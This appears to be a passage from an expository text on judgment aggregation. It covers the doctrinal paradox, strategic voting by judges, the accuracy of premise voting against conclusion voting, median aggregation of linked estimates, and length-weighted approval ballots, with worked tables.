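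Dietrich and List analyse this example in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), with a tenure committee in place of the court. They distinguish the opportunity to manipulate, which depends only on the rule, from the incentive, which depends on what the voter wants. Judge 3's false answer wins one point and loses another:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 3's belief | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Court's position if judge 3 is honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
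| Court's position if judge 3 denies q | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A judge who cares only about the verdict prefers the last row. A judge who cares only about the premises, perhaps because the findings will bind later courts, prefers the row above it. This judge never gains by lying under premise voting, since the court decides each premise by an ordinary majority. A judge who gives all three answers equal weight is indifferent between the two rows, because the court agrees with judge 3 on one answer in each.

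If every judge cares only about the verdict, those who oppose liability do best to deny both premises, and those who favour it do best to affirm both. Each premise then gets as many votes as the conclusion would, so premise voting and conclusion voting produce the same verdict. In the five-judge court, that verdict would depend on whether judges 4 and 5 oppose liability or left r blank because they thought it followed automatically.

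Voters who care about the truth can still have an incentive to misreport. A judge who is convinced that the defendant is not liable may see a false answer on q as the way to a correct verdict. People also do not always want a group to adopt their beliefs. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, the owner of an oil company believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but does not want a committee to say so, because higher taxes would follow. The owner might misreport even if their report alone decided the committee's judgment.

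### Honesty and separate decisions

Dietrich and List's main result covers rules that accept any combination of consistent and complete ballots. Under such a rule, voters can never bring the group's answer on a proposition into line with their own by misreporting if and only if the rule meets two conditions:

- It decides each proposition separately.
- Extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it.

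If both conditions hold, a voter's answer on p affects only the result on p, and an honest answer can only help. If the result on p also depends on answers about q, some voter can sometimes change it by lying about q.

The same two conditions guarantee that voting honestly is always the best strategy for voters who care about every proposition, meaning they never object when the group comes to agree with them on one more proposition without ceasing to agree on any other. The guarantee may fail for voters with other aims, such as the oil company's owner.

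Rules that are immune to manipulation therefore face the same limits as rules that count votes on each proposition separately. If the ballot includes the legal rule, as it did earlier with proposition d, only a dictatorship is immune to manipulation, always consistent and complete, and able to accept or reject each proposition. If the law is fixed, requiring unanimity to accept p, q and r also meets these conditions. Conclusion voting and high quotas avoid manipulation by leaving questions undecided.

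The link between honest voting and deciding each question separately holds even when ballots are inconsistent. But if judges may tick any combination of boxes, a court must fix the verdict in advance to guarantee complete, consistent answers and prevent manipulation, as it must with any rule that counts the votes on each question separately.

The maximum-agreement rule can be manipulated because its result for r depends on the votes for p and q. With honest ballots from the original three judges, (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) tie with five agreements each. If judge 2 casts (0,0,0) instead, then (0,1,0) wins with six, and a liability verdict is no longer possible.

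Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how one compares tied outcomes. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) considers two definitions. One requires every outcome of the false ballot to be better for the voter than every outcome of the honest ballot, and the other requires at least one outcome of the false ballot to be better than all the honest ones. Judge 2's false ballot meets neither, because the three tied outcomes of the honest ballot already included (1,0,0), judge 2's own position. If the organiser breaks ties by lot, the false ballot still gives judge 2 an advantage, which judge 2 will probably notice.

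Votes on arguments are also open to manipulation. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) tests three rules for combining voters' labellings under several assumptions about what voters want, and finds that the rules mostly fail to prevent manipulation.

### Why a consistency check does not stop false ballots

A voter who changes only the answers that affect the count may submit a ballot that breaks the constraint. Suppose a judge believes (1,1,1) but, out of sympathy, wants the defendant to win. Under premise voting, the judge only needs to deny q. If the judge leaves r ticked, the ballot is (1,0,1).

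Rejecting such ballots would not prevent strategic voting. The judge can untick r, which premise voting ignores, and submit (1,0,0). A judge can give any false answers on the premises and still submit a consistent ballot. Judge 3's false ballot, (0,0,0), was already consistent.

A consistency check is no more effective under the maximum-agreement rule. A voter helps an outcome most by submitting an exact copy of it, which increases the outcome's lead over each rival by the full number of answers on which the two differ. So if ties are broken in a fixed order, a voter who can bring about an outcome with an inconsistent ballot can also do so with a consistent one.

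Requiring consistent ballots can give voters a new reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose that judges 4 and 5 sincerely believe (1,1,0) because of a defence that the ballot does not list. If this answer is not allowed and they care most about the verdict, they have to deny a premise they believe in order to vote for the defendant. If both deny q, its support falls from four votes to two, and the defendant wins under premise voting. The court also records that the defendant did not do the action, although only judge 2 believes this. Neither judge could have changed the verdict alone, because each premise originally passed by four votes to one.

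A budget limit on ballots has a similar effect. A councillor who likes all three projects but may tick only two has reason to leave out the one that seems sure to pass.

Some researchers hope that manipulation will be too hard to calculate. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that deciding whether a voter can gain by lying under premise voting is NP-complete. The proof assumes that the false ballot must be complete and consistent, and that voters want the group to agree with them on as many answers as possible. The result offers little protection in practice, because it describes the worst case, and a judge with three boxes can try every ballot by hand.

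### The chance of a correct verdict

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group voting on one yes-or-no question. If the voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, extend this set-up to two premises and a conclusion that is true when both premises are. They assume an odd number of voters who judge independently and have the same chance θ of being right about each premise. The premises are independent of each other and equally likely to be true, and being right about one does not make a voter more likely to be right about the other. Each voter draws the conclusion that follows from their own answers, so every ballot is consistent.

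Take three judges with θ = 0.6, and suppose that each premise is true half the time. The chance that the majority is right about one premise is

M = θ³ + 3θ²(1 − θ) = 0.648.

If both premises are true, premise voting gives the right verdict when the majority is right about both, which has a chance of M², or 42 per cent. An individual judge finds liability only by being right about both premises, which has a chance of 0.36, and the chance that at least two of the three do so is 29.5 per cent. If only p is true, premise voting goes wrong only when the majority is right about p and wrong about q, which has a chance of 0.648 × 0.352, or 22.8 per cent. The other figures follow in the same way:

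| True state of the case | Premise voting is right | Conclusion voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| One premise true | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Neither premise true | 87.6% | 93.1% |
| Average over all cases | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Right for the right reasons | 42.0% | 29.5% |

The average counts the second row twice, because either premise can be the true one. Conclusion voting has a slightly higher average. The defendant should win in three-quarters of cases, and a judge can often reach that verdict despite misjudging the premises, for instance by rejecting the true one and accepting the false one.

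The last row excludes such lucky mistakes. Premise voting is right for the right reasons when a majority is right about each premise, even if the two majorities differ, whereas conclusion voting requires a single majority whose members are right about both. Premise voting can never do worse by this standard, because a majority that is right about both premises is also a majority that is right about each.

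With 11 judges of the same ability, premise voting also gives the right verdict slightly more often than conclusion voting, in 78.4 per cent of cases against 77.6 per cent. It gives the right verdict for the right reasons in 56.8 per cent of cases, against 16.6 per cent for conclusion voting.

In general, Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion voting gives the right verdict more often only in some cases where the group is small, its members are not very competent, or the premises are seldom true. Whether this advantage matters depends on the purpose of the vote. A court that must explain its decision needs the right reasons. But Bovens and Rabinowicz note that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief from a reliable method, and by that standard conclusion voting can be the better source.

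### How much weight to give the conclusion

*Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) places the maximum-agreement rule between these two procedures on a single scale. It multiplies each disagreement about the conclusion by a weight t before adding up the distances. Premise voting corresponds to t = 0, maximum agreement to t = 1, and conclusion voting to the limit as t grows without bound. The paper makes largely the same assumptions as Bovens and Rabinowicz, including that ballots are consistent.

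Suppose that both premises are true and the group is very large. About a share θ of voters then accept each premise, and a share θ² accept the conclusion. The group reaches the right verdict if

(2θ − 1) + t(2θ² − 1) > 0.

For t = 0, this requires θ to be above 0.5. For t = 1, it requires θ + θ² to be above 1, so θ must exceed about 0.618. Conclusion voting requires θ to be above about 0.707. In a large group, a rule almost always rejects a true conclusion if θ is below the rule's threshold. All three rules almost always reject a false conclusion if θ is above 0.5.

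Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend giving the conclusion little weight unless the group is small and its members barely competent. They tested whether this advice survives changes to the model:

- Wrongly accepting the conclusion may be worse than wrongly rejecting it. With 11 voters and θ = 0.7, low weights remained best even when a wrong acceptance cost as much as a right decision gained.
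- The premises may be correlated. With seven voters, low weights did best at θ = 2/3, but a weight of about 1 did better at θ = 3/5.
- An outside decision-maker may know exactly how competent the voters are and how likely the premises are to be true. With 11 voters, premise voting came close to the best that such a person could do.

When a decision-maker has to guess the voters' competence, overestimating it is better than underestimating it, because overestimating leads to much the same decisions as premise voting.

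Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, separate the two kinds of error using ROC analysis, a method from signal detection. For each rule, they calculate the chance of finding liability when both premises are true and the chance of finding it when only one is true. Of the cases where the defendant is not liable, the second is the most likely to mislead the group. They again assume an odd number of independent, equally competent voters with θ above one-half, and independent judgments on the two premises.

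Besides premise and conclusion voting, they study a rule they call "path-by-path". For consistent ballots, it finds liability exactly when the maximum-agreement rule makes liability the sole winner. The table gives their results for 11 voters:

| Voters' accuracy θ | Chance of finding liability | Premise voting | Maximum agreement | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | When it is right | 56.8% | 25.7% | 16.6% |
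| | When it is wrong | 18.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | When it is right | 85.0% | 60.5% | 47.3% |
| | When it is wrong | 7.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | When it is right | 97.7% | 90.5% | 83.4% |
| | When it is wrong | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If both errors count equally, premise voting is best for every group size and every level of competence in the model. Conclusion voting did slightly better in the three-judge calculation because the defendant deserved to win three times out of four in that example.

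If wrongly finding liability is the worse error, with weight w against 1 − w for wrongly finding no liability, the best rule depends on w. Premise voting remains best whenever w is below θ, and often for somewhat higher values. For 11 voters with θ = 0.6, premise voting is best up to a w of about 0.69, maximum agreement from there to about 0.82, and conclusion voting above that.

More accurate voters help more than additional ones. A court that uses premise voting needs 95 judges to recognise a valid claim 95 per cent of the time if θ is 0.6, but only nine if θ is 0.8.

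All these figures apply to judges who vote honestly. If every judge cares only about the verdict and votes to get the one they favour, premise voting becomes equivalent to conclusion voting. For 11 judges with θ = 0.7, the chance of recognising a valid claim then falls from 85.0 to 47.3 per cent. An organiser who chooses premise voting for its accuracy therefore needs a reason to expect honest answers on the premises.

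### Questions with many possible answers

Groups also estimate quantities. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess, the middle one when all are put in order, was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study such estimates when the questions are connected. In their example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

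| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's estimates are consistent, but multiplying the first two medians gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, not 2,900 billion. Averages do not multiply correctly either. For yes-or-no questions, the median is the majority answer, so the doctrinal paradox is a special case of this problem.

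Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid it while meeting all of these conditions, if some minimally inconsistent set contains answers to three or more questions:

- The rule handles any consistent estimates.
- Its result is always consistent.
- It treats all voters equally.
- When the group is split between two positions, it favours neither position in advance.
- It decides each question separately.
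- Its result stays the same if a voter switches to the group's position.

They also prove that a rule must satisfy the last two conditions to be immune to manipulation, so no rule that is immune to manipulation can satisfy the first four.

The median meets every condition except a consistent result, and nobody can manipulate it. Expert 1's estimate of output per worker is already above the median, so raising it has no effect. If the group used the average instead, the same expert could raise the group's figure from 103,000 to 116,000 euros by reporting 155,000. The size of a wild guess also doesn't affect the median. Because the answers only have to be ranked, the median works for grades and for answers such as "likely" and "very likely".

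Under conditions like those of the jury theorem, the median is likely to be correct in large groups. Suppose that voters judge independently and are equally reliable, and that on every question each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high and a better than even chance of not guessing too low. The median of a larger group is then at least as likely to be exactly right as that of a smaller group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The probability that the medians are inconsistent with one another approaches 0, because the true answers are consistent.

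Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic. In the contract case, judges who are usually right about each premise can still be wrong about liability more often than not, which violates the assumption that they are competent on every question. Shared evidence can also mislead everyone at once. A second theorem therefore assumes only that voters are more often reliable than misled, and that they judge independently once we account for all shared influences. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy generally stays below certainty.

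One way to restore consistency is to take medians only for the premises and calculate the rest. If output per worker and the number of workers are the premises, GDP is 2,756 billion euros. But if GDP and the number of workers are the premises, output per worker rises from 106,000 to about 111,500 euros, so the result again depends on the choice of premises.

Experts can also manipulate calculated answers. Suppose expert 1 thinks that 2,756 billion is too low. By reporting 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, this expert can raise the median number of workers to 27.4 million and the calculated GDP to about 2,904 billion. If expert 1 leaves the other two estimates unchanged, the ballot violates the constraint, because 116,000 times 27.4 million is about 3,178 billion. Expert 1 could hide the false report by changing the GDP estimate to match, which wouldn't affect the result.

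### Approval ballots as evidence

When exactly one answer is right, voters who are unsure can approve every answer they think possible. Allouche, Lang and Yger argue in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) that shorter ballots are then usually more reliable. If voters are asked to identify the language in a recording, someone who approves only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more about the language than someone who also approves Persian and Turkish.

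In their basic model, voters are independent and equally reliable, and a ballot becomes less probable the further it is from the true answer. The most likely answer is then the one with the most approvals after weighting each ballot according to its length. The weights depend on how one measures distance:

- If distance is the number of boxes on which the ballot differs from the true answer, every ballot has the same weight, and the rule is ordinary approval voting.
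- If one divides that number by the number of answers that are on the ballot, true or both, a ballot with j approvals has a weight of 1/j.

Suppose that two voters approve only Arabic, a third approves Hebrew and Persian, a fourth approves Hebrew and Turkish, and a fifth approves Hebrew, Persian and Turkish. Ordinary approval voting chooses Hebrew by three votes to two. If each approval instead counts for 1/j, where j is the number of languages the voter approves, Arabic wins by 2 to 4/3.

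Allouche and colleagues tested such rules on three sets of image-labelling tasks, and those based on their models outperformed ordinary approval voting. But the rules rely on honest voters. A voter who wants a particular answer to win could give it more weight by leaving out other plausible answers.

The idea of giving longer ballots less weight applies when a court's ballot lists its four consistent packages. A judge who approves both (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) is sure of p but not of q, and so gives less information than a judge who approves one package. The idea does not apply when the ballot lists p, q and r separately. A judge who votes (1,1,1) then ticks more items than one who votes (1,0,0) but is just as definite, so the weighting would only penalise judges who find liability.

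Requiring ballots of a fixed length can also waste information. Allouche and colleagues cite a result by Caragiannis and Micha on how many approval ballots are needed to recover a true ranking of the alternatives. The number of ballots grows exponentially if every voter must approve the same number of alternatives, but much more slowly if the number approved varies at random.

### Accuracy when ballots break the constraint

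In their comparisons, Bovens and Rabinowicz, Hartmann and colleagues, and Alabert and Farré assume that each voter's conclusion follows from that voter's premises. The figures for premise voting hold without this assumption, because the procedure ignores what voters say about the conclusion. The accuracy of the other rules depends on why ballots are inconsistent.

Suppose that one in five judges who accept both premises forgets to tick r, and that the court counts the blank as a rejection. When both premises are true, the share of a large court that ticks r falls from θ² to 0.8θ². The accuracy each rule needs to recognise a valid claim then changes as follows:

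| Rule | All ballots consistent | One in five omits r |
|---|---|---|
| Premise voting | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Maximum agreement | 0.618 | 0.656 |
| Conclusion voting | 0.707 | 0.791 |

Inconsistent ballots can also make conclusion voting more accurate. Suppose judges assess r directly instead of deriving it from the premises, with the same accuracy θ and independently of their other answers. Many ballots will then break the constraint, but a large court will recognise a valid claim whenever θ is above one-half. With three judges and θ = 0.6, however, conclusion voting would be right only 64.8 per cent of the time, less often than either procedure with consistent ballots.

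Blanks that mean "no opinion" need separate treatment. *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions* (Terzopoulou, 2021) studies honesty and accuracy for voters who leave questions unanswered, and interprets an abstention as having no opinion. The court could apply that approach to judges 4 and 5 only if it knew that they had no opinion on r.
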